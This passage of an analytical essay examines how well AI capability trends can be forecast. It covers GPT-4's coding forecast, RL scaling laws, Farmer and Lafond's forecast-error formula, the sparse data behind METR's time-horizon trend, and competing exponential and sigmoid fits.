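Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was probable enough to compete with the right answer, and nothing guarantees an opposite change on another question. They suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of every wrong answer on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, but among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones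 varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known forecast of an ability accompanied the forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted this formula, in which C is training compute and α and k are positive constants:

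−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Taking logarithms helps in the p¹⁰ example because the logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p, which turns the apparent leap back into a gradual curve. If only one exact ten-token program counted as correct, minus the log of the pass rate would be ten times the average loss per token, which is known to follow a power law. Real programming problems have many correct solutions, so this justification is loose, and OpenAI presents the formula only as an approximate pattern it found.

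A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The report's chart covers the third-easiest group and shows GPT-4 on the predicted line. OpenAI says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report doesn't give the size of any errors.

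This is good evidence that an ability can be predictable across three orders of magnitude of compute. But the forecast was for the average log pass rate, whereas developers usually publish the share of problems solved (67% for GPT-4). Two models with the same average log pass rate can solve very different shares of problems. For example, a model that solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time has an ordinary average of 50.5%. A model that solves both 10% of the time has the same average log pass rate but an ordinary average of 10%.

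The method can't be applied to problems that the smaller models never solve. These problems matter more than the ones it covers, because a developer deciding on safeguards most needs warning of abilities that smaller models lack.

OpenAI also reported a task on which results from earlier models would have misled a forecaster. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can use the odds to judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how the bet turned out. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a trend line through the earlier results would have pointed in the wrong direction, however well it fitted them.

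### Predicting the score in two steps

Many researchers now predict a loss from the model's size and data, then predict a task score from that loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach because the usual power laws for loss couldn't accurately describe task scores. Its "ladder" is a series of small models that supplies the data for both steps. Lourie, Hu and Cho list Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that used a similar method. Both projects used the loss on the task itself, which avoids some of the dilution from averaging over general text.

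The second step usually needs a curve that starts near chance and levels off below 100%. For a test with four choices, an illustrative version is:

score = 25% + 75% × σ(10 × (1 − loss))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR and Epoch AI use. At a loss of 1.00 the score is 62.5%, and at 0.95 it is 71.7%, so an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about nine points. Between losses of 0.50 and 0.45, the same error shifts it by only about a fifth of a point. Equally accurate loss predictions can therefore lead to score forecasts of very different quality. If all the small models have losses well above 1, they will all score near 25%, and their scores will give very little information about where the steep part of the curve begins.

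Training a ladder costs money, and outsiders usually can't reproduce a company's recipe. Observational scaling laws avoid both problems by using existing models. One such law, based on about 100 public models, explains their benchmark scores with a few underlying capabilities, much as the ECI does with one. The law assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. With this approach, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from smaller models alone. Forecasters still need test results from some models in a new family to estimate its efficiency.

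The 39% figure comes from a check on the second step, from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho used results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 to test whether each task's score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. This held for 18 of the 46 tasks. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or shot up after a flat start.

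The 61% figure describes one collection of tasks, one set of models and one simple functional form, so it doesn't mean that 61% of all abilities are unpredictable. A task in the last group might closely follow an S-shaped curve, although such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Lourie, Hu and Cho also say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, the result shows that a task won't necessarily scale smoothly just because others have.

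Gadre and colleagues argued that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than individual tasks do. An average is useful for judging whether a larger model will be better overall, but much less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, because a large change on one task in fifty barely changes the average.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The methods above mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL can improve a model's score without changing its pretraining loss, so a forecast based only on that loss will miss the improvement. This problem has become more serious as developers have used more compute for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute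 for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They fitted a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The paper uses a sigmoid instead of the power law used for pretraining because the sigmoid's fits were more stable.

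Their main test used a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and predicted the results up to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. The results of a larger model did too, when they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. The score was the average success rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems, picked at random from the training collection and kept out of training.

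These extrapolations are much shorter than OpenAI's. The 8-billion-parameter forecast covered only a doubling of compute, within a single run, on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Doubling compute changes the success rate little near the ceiling of a sigmoid. For example, if R₀ were 20%, A 60%, C_mid 10,000 GPU-hours and B 1, the success rate would be 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000, so a forecast of no improvement would be wrong by three points. Khatri and colleagues found a consistent upward trend on AIME, a separate mathematics competition, but they fitted and tested their curve on the held-out problems, not on AIME.

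The law may be more useful for choosing between training methods. Some changes raised the estimated ceiling, such as computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised it from 52% to 61%. Many others mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore end up worse in a long one, and developers can use the fitted curves to spot this before paying for the long run.

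*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolations to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. According to the paper, scores usually level off only after far more RL than most researchers can afford. An estimate of the ceiling from a short run therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

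### Conditions for a good prediction

A forecast of ability is most likely to be accurate when the smaller models already succeed some of the time, they differ enough to show a trend, and training and testing conditions stay the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores appeared unrelated to loss in one group of models but showed a trend in a second group, which covered a wider range of losses.

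Details of the test can also matter. Two separate studies had ten tasks in common, and Lourie, Hu and Cho show three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. The studies also differed in other ways, including model architecture, so the number of choices may not be the whole explanation.

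Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion, though the models and their test scores stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on text from C4, both groups followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

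Loss predicts a model's abilities much better when the training data stay fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes, architectures or hyperparameters differ. They checked this with two architectures on several tasks that small models could already partly do, and the results fell on the same curve.

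A developer can use the correspondence between loss and abilities to choose between two designs without forecasting any ability. The design that needs less compute to reach each loss will also need less to reach the accompanying abilities. But the correspondence doesn't show which abilities will accompany a loss that no model has yet reached, and Lourie and colleagues warn that it breaks when the data change. Developers often change the data between model generations.

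## How many data points does a forecast need?

In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore plotted the number of components on a chip for a handful of years and found that it had doubled about every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he extended the line by ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. This trend became known as Moore's law. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* gives an intermediate figure of 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. Extending the original line from 1975 to 1985 would therefore have overshot the revised one by a factor of 32.

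Researchers have tested how far ahead a short record can support a forecast, using data on dozens of technologies, and found no fixed minimum number of data points. A few points can be enough to forecast a year or two ahead, but the same few become inadequate as the forecast extends further.

### Tests on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Their paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), backtests six formulas on these records, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production doubles.

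Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 2.5% a year, but the forecasts themselves can be off by more than 2.5% a year. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

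The formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Such overfitting happens because a formula with more adjustable constants can match both the trend and the random variation in a short record. A forecaster who wants a more flexible curve therefore needs more data.

### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a simple trend forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

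y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n(t) with mean zero and standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15, so the price fell by about 10% in a typical year but rose in roughly one year in four. In an AI forecast, y could be the logarithm of the time horizon, and μ would be positive.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which requires m + 1 data points. This average equals the latest value minus the earliest, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value.

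This forecast can go wrong because of future shocks and because of past ones. Future shocks accumulate, and since each has a variance of K², τ of them have a variance of τK². Past shocks distort the estimated drift. An average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

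variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the part in brackets for short and long records. Its last column converts the total to a typical error in the price itself, using the noise level of solar panels.

| Past changes (m) | Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the estimated drift (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 9.2 | factor of 1.6 |
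| 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 | factor of 1.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 66.7 | 86.7 | factor of 4.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 13.3 | 33.3 | factor of 2.4 |

Five years ahead, a forecast based on 30 past changes is only slightly more accurate than one based on six. Twenty years ahead, the forecast based on six is much less accurate, and most of its error comes from the badly estimated drift. The two sources of error are equal when τ = m, so as a rough rule, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source when the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

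The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K, but in practice K must be estimated from the same few points. Farmer and Lafond measured squared errors relative to the estimated noise, and estimating K multiplied the expected value of that ratio by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), where m is the number of changes. The factor is 1.07 for 30 changes and 1.67 for six. It becomes infinite at three changes, so a forecaster can fit a trend line to four points but can't get a usable estimate of its average squared error.

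### How well the formula held up

Farmer and Lafond backtested the method on 53 technologies, using only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks aren't fully independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well up to 20 years ahead. Errors kept falling as they increased the number of yearly changes used for each forecast from 4 to 16.

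The backtest produced 8,212 forecasts, but they overlap, so they provide much less evidence than that number suggests. A record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5) ÷ 2 forecasts, because the method pairs every possible starting year with every later year. By that formula, 79 years of data on milk in the United States account for 2,701 of the forecasts, about a third of the total, while a typical chemical with 13 years of data contributes 28. Farmer and Lafond knew about the overlap. They simulated copies of the whole data set to see how much the results could vary by chance, and found that weighting each technology equally made no qualitative difference.

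The choice of technologies is harder to correct for. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster working partway through the period would not have had. Their results therefore apply best to technologies that really are improving, and are less useful for judging the risk of mistaking a lucky run for a trend.

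### Counting the models in METR's trend

METR fits its trend lines to few models. The table counts the frontier models behind each line. In the later versions, a frontier model is one that set a new record when it came out.

| Version | Fitting window | Frontier models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 11 | 212 days |
| Revised paper, with o3 | 2019 to 2025 | 12 | 207 days |
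| Original tasks, later models added | 2019 to 2025 | 17 | 196 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 11, plus 3 carried over | 196 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 11 | 131 days |

In Time Horizon 1.1, a January 2026 update, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It kept the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for the longest trend.

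The shortest windows contain even fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had six frontier models from 2024 and 2025 in their first version and seven in the revision, and said they had little confidence in a trend based on so few. Their doubling time for 2024 models alone rose from 104 days in the first version to 143 in the revision, while the doubling time for the whole window hardly changed. Time Horizon 1.1 gives 89 days for the period since 2024, with no confidence interval.

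The forecast depends heavily on the choice of window. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in that update, almost exactly five doublings short of one working month. Five doublings take 2.7 years with a doubling time of 196 days, 1.8 years with 131 days and 1.2 years with 89 days. There are too few models here to settle, on their own, whether progress really sped up in 2024.

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so only a longer record would improve the estimate. Monthly data would give twelve times as many points as yearly data over the same period but no better estimate of the drift. METR's first forecast looked about five years ahead from six years of data, which corresponds to the first row of the earlier table and a total of 9.2. With about one year of data, the total would be 5 + 25 = 30, and the typical error would be 1.8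 times as large, however many models came out that year.

Nobody has shown that time horizons follow a random walk, though, and METR's regression makes the more favourable assumption that each model's distance from the trend line is temporary, so extra models help to average out the noise. Some deviations are surely temporary, such as those caused by a lucky set of runs, but others persist because developers who find a better training method keep using it. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk forecast technology costs more accurately on average than a regression on time, especially at short range.

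### Why fifteen models are not fifteen observations

METR gives models the same tasks, and they mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. If a trend line rests on fifteen models, their errors are therefore not independent, and an overestimate for one is less likely to be offset by an underestimate for another.

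An error changes the slope only if it affects early and late models differently. For example, if a suite's eight-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, the slope will be too steep, because the newest models score higher while GPT-4, which fails nearly all long tasks anyway, does not.

Averaging over more models cannot reveal how much a trend depends on the choice of tasks if all the models took the same test. When METR changed the tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change to the revised horizons and thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

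Many models also come from the same developers. METR's update lists the old horizons of twelve models, six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one from xAI. Two of OpenAI's five are versions of GPT-4 released in the same year, with nearly identical horizons on the new tasks (3.5 and 3.6 minutes). They count as two data points, but a forecaster learns little more from both than from one. Methods also spread between companies. If several developers adopt a new kind of training in the same year, their models may all rise above the old trend line for that one reason, but a regression will treat each model as separate evidence.

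Repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of models and tasks. If the runs were independent and the fitted success rates correct, the figure would have been about 60%. An eighth attempt at a task that a model has already failed seven times is therefore mostly redundant. The 228 tasks also overlap, since they belong to just 79 families of similar tasks, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

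A forecaster can gain false confidence in the same way when two methods agree. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) backtested Moore's law and Wright's law, again with five past changes. In the vast majority of cases, both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two curves fitted to the same record is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

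Published intervals usually account for only some of these problems. METR calculates its interval for the doubling time by redrawing task families, tasks and runs, but keeps the set of models fixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* redraws the models 10,000 times but leaves out uncertainty about the tasks. Redrawing models one by one also treats them as independent, so the range may be too narrow if models from the same developer or period tend to have similar errors.

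### Keeping only the record-setters

METR fits its main trend only to models that set a new record, which cut the 33 models on the original tasks to 17. This makes sense for a forecast of what the best AI will be able to do, because including a weak model released in 2025 would lower the trend line without adding information about the frontier.

But the filter is more likely to admit models whose measured horizons happen to be too high, and an inflated score may then keep out a slightly better model whose score was not inflated. The sequence of records also never falls, by definition, so it looks more orderly than the underlying measurements.

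The slope can change if the number of contenders changes. Suppose several models are equally capable, and each one's measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest-scoring of two will appear, on average, 0.28 doublings better than it is, and the highest-scoring of ten 0.77. If a tester measures two contenders in an early year and ten in a later one, the trend will overstate growth by about half a doubling. This is a 5% exaggeration over six years with ten real doublings, but 16% over a single year with three. The true effect on METR's trend is probably smaller, because much of the error is common to all the models and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

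*The Customer Is the Builder* also follows METR's practice of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Those measurements are the least reliable, but because they are also the highest, omitting them could make the fitted line too shallow if the newest models really have pulled ahead of it.

### How far the newest model can move the line

In a regression, points near either end of the window affect the slope most. Suppose eleven models are released at even intervals over six years, with a doubling time of 212 days. If the last model's horizon is twice as long as the line predicts, refitting shortens the doubling time by 4%, to about 203 days. With six models spread over one year and a doubling time of 104 days, the same deviation shortens it by 17%, to about 86 days.

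Something like this happened when Kwa and colleagues added o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes and lay clearly above the long-run trend. The doubling time for the whole window fell from 212 days to 207, and the central forecast for one-month tasks moved from late 2029 to mid-2029. Other revisions to the paper may have contributed.

An error of one doubling in the newest point is quite possible. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so it gave little evidence of where the model's abilities ended. With 31 such tasks, the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes, which still allows an error of about one doubling in either direction. The newest model therefore has the most influence on the slope but one of the least certain measurements. A forecaster can check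 how much the forecast depends on that model by refitting the line without it.

### What more points cannot cure

Even an unlimited record of past data would not remove the error from future shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the total error variance for a forecast 20 years ahead falls from 86.7 with six past changes to 33.3 with thirty, but it never falls below 20.

Additional past data improves a forecast only if the process that produced it continues. More data from before 1965 would have given Moore a better estimate of how fast chips had been improving, but would not have helped him predict that the pace would later halve. Farmer and Lafond's records included several lasting changes of trend, yet longer windows still gave better forecasts on average. This is a reason not to discard old data too quickly, but it is weaker support for using GPT-2 to help estimate the slope for models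 trained in a very different way.

Testing more models does not make the tasks more like real work. Results from a hundred models on METR's suite would all be affected by the same differences between its tasks and an ordinary software job. They would also depend on one organisation's measurements, and several different curves might still fit them equally well.

Farmer and Lafond dealt with short records by pooling data on many technologies. They assumed that all the technologies' costs follow the same kind of random process, with a different drift and noise level for each, and then checked the predicted errors against thousands of past forecasts. AI forecasters could use their formula for forecast errors, but it is based on the cost of a unit of something, such as a kilogram of a chemical or a watt of solar capacity. A time horizon is a different kind of quantity, and there isn't yet a decade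 of comparable AI measurements to test whether its errors grow in the same way.

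## Can the data show which curve progress follows?

METR's measurements up to early 2026 are consistent with exponential growth, with faster-than-exponential growth, and with some curves that level off. A forecaster has to choose among these curves mostly for reasons outside the data, and the choice can move a forecast by years.

### Three curves with the same past

Suppose the time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months. A sigmoid that starts out the same way but levels off at a ceiling follows this formula:

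sigmoid = exponential ÷ (1 + exponential ÷ ceiling)

While the exponential is far below the ceiling, the divisor is close to 1, so the two curves nearly coincide. The table compares the exponential with two sigmoids, one that levels off at 10,000 minutes (about a working month) and one that levels off at 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours).

| Year | Exponential (minutes) | Sigmoid with ceiling of 10,000 | Sigmoid with ceiling of 1,000 |
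|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

After four years the lower sigmoid is only 20% below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so a single measurement that imprecise couldn't reveal the gap. Measurements of earlier models would add little, because the gap in year three is only 6%. By year eight, however, the exponential is 67 times as high as the lower sigmoid.

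A sigmoid is steepest at its inflection, halfway to the ceiling. At that point the horizon is half what the exponential predicts, and the doubling time is twice what it was at the start. So even at the inflection, the two curves differ by only one doubling, which is about the size of the error in METR's newest measurements.

Kwa and colleagues gave much the same reason for not fitting a sigmoid. They saw no sign of levelling off, so they considered it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come. Their exponential had only two adjustable constants and still accounted for at least 96% of the variation among 12 frontier models, so they expected a more flexible curve to overfit. They saw the same difficulty with faster growth, such as a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. If that growth is slow enough, the curve is almost identical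 to an ordinary exponential over a few years.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's release. If that fit is right, the horizon was already gaining fewer minutes each month than the month before.

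The sigmoid fitted the past much better than METR's exponential by the measure they reported, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they calculated the error on the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, and the two methods weight the same mistake very differently. Suppose a curve puts GPT-5's horizon at 110 minutes instead of 137 and GPT-4's at eight minutes instead of four. In minutes, the squared error is 729 for GPT-5 and 16 for GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-5 is off by about a third of a doubling and GPT-4 by a whole one, so the squared error for GPT-4 is about ten times as large.

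A curve fitted to raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and can be badly wrong about GPT-2 without hurting its score. It will also tend to beat METR's line on error in raw minutes, which METR's line was never meant to minimise. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable constant, and the test used the same 15 models as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and describe the comparison as unfair.

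### Base ability and reasoning

They also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their account, developers first improved models by adding data and parameters, until the cost of doing so became prohibitive. Training models to reason at length before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then drove a new burst of progress. Their formula is:

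horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability are each a sigmoid function of the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026.

Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections:

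f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here x is time and each factor stands for one technology. A technology grows exponentially well before its inflection and adds almost no further growth well after it. With three technologies, ability at first multiplies by about e³, or 20, in each unit of time. This falls to about e², or 7, once one technology has levelled off, and to about 2.7 once two have. After all three have levelled off, growth almost stops. The theorem shows that the product stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential up to time zero, and between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling after the last inflection.

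On a logarithmic chart, this product can only get flatter with time, but METR's trend got steeper in 2024, if it changed at all. The fitted formula can reproduce a steepening because the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term lets a new technology start multiplying ability partway through. That also means growth can resume whenever someone invents another such technology. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that forecasting AI then comes down to whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to others.

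They replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials and got a mean squared error of 2,875, which they take as support for sigmoid growth. That support is weak, because the exponential version could have fit much better. When γ₂ is close to zero, it turns into METR's own curve, which had an error of 340, about an eighth as large. They fitted the exponential version to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on raw horizons, so its high error may reflect that mismatch more than the shape of progress.

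The paper's stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and it called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats the modest aim and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The evidence supports the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile better than it supports the claim that capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

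### What the next models did

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but it is twice the curve's height at the inflection. METR had measured time horizons of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A sigmoid with its inflection between those two points, in June, levels off at roughly four hours.

METR's January 2026 update had already estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models. That is above four hours, but the interval started at 170 minutes, so the true horizon could plausibly have been below four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, according to Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

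METR measured these later models on its enlarged set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling of the sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025 by the same amount gives a little over six hours, only about half of the figure for Opus 4.6, so that sigmoid was wrong.

METR's long-run exponential didn't predict well either. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours on the enlarged task set. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 was well above that, though its measurement is uncertain too.

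The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from that spring's AI models couldn't distinguish between the two. The plateau it predicts comes after that date, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. If progress had levelled off at 20 hours that summer, those tasks couldn't have shown it reliably.

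### Forecasts that flattened too early

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) lists the failed sigmoid first among several similar mistakes. Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI forecasting, accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects to treating this as a reason to expect the end now.

Another of his cases is solar power. A. E. Hoekstra's chart of World Energy Outlook forecasts shows that successive editions predicted the amount of solar capacity added each year would level off or even drop, but it kept growing each time. Similarly, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to decline more slowly, but they kept falling at the old pace. South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, after many projections that it would do so sooner.

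These cases show that a forecaster can be right that a trend must flatten and still give no useful estimate of when. They don't show how often such forecasts fail, because Alexander picked them for having failed. A fair count would include trends that flattened when forecasters said they would. His essay does include one trend that flattened, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which reached its limits before another replaced it, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. This closely resembles Ge and colleagues' account of stacked technologies.

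Alexander concludes that anyone who expects AI to level off below some worrying point has to explain why. The explanation must be either a model of what drives progress or a reason to depart from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has. This requirement is reasonable, but it applies equally to someone who extends the exponential for another five years.

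### Four shapes, one record

Jonas Moss compared the curves more systematically in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss added GPT-5.2 to the results from METR's enlarged set of tasks and reanalysed them with a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions about how plausible each value is and revises them using the data. The model estimated each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

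Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The first was a straight line, which means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, because ability works like the logarithm of the horizon. The second was a quadratic, in which growth keeps accelerating. The third was a power law, which can bend either way but bent upwards when fitted. The fourth was a sigmoid with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well and scored nearly the same at predicting results left out of the fit. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches two thresholds, with 95% intervals.

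| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
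| Sigmoid | Almost never | Almost never |

Some scenario models use task horizons as long as 125 years as thresholds, and these models also tend to assume superexponential growth. The three curves that keep growing differ by ten months on when the horizon reaches one month, and by more than two and a half years on when it reaches 125 years. The sigmoid almost never reaches either length. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours doesn't rule out the sigmoid, because 16 hours is only about a tenth of a working month.

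Moss warns that every interval in the table is too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's paper, replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes wouldn't fit the older models well. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards, which would mean growth close to exponential. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full record, and their scores were even closer together than before. The older models put a visible kink in the data that no single smooth curve fitted well. Kwa's guess may still be right, but the refit didn't confirm it. Moss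 prefers to leave the older models out, arguing that they provide little evidence about growth after the kink.

Which curve fits better also depends on the measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and penalised the hyperbola for its extra constant. On METR's 50% horizon, the support was split almost evenly, with 55% for the exponential and 45% for the hyperbola. The post then defined a different horizon, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, the hyperbola got 99% of the support.

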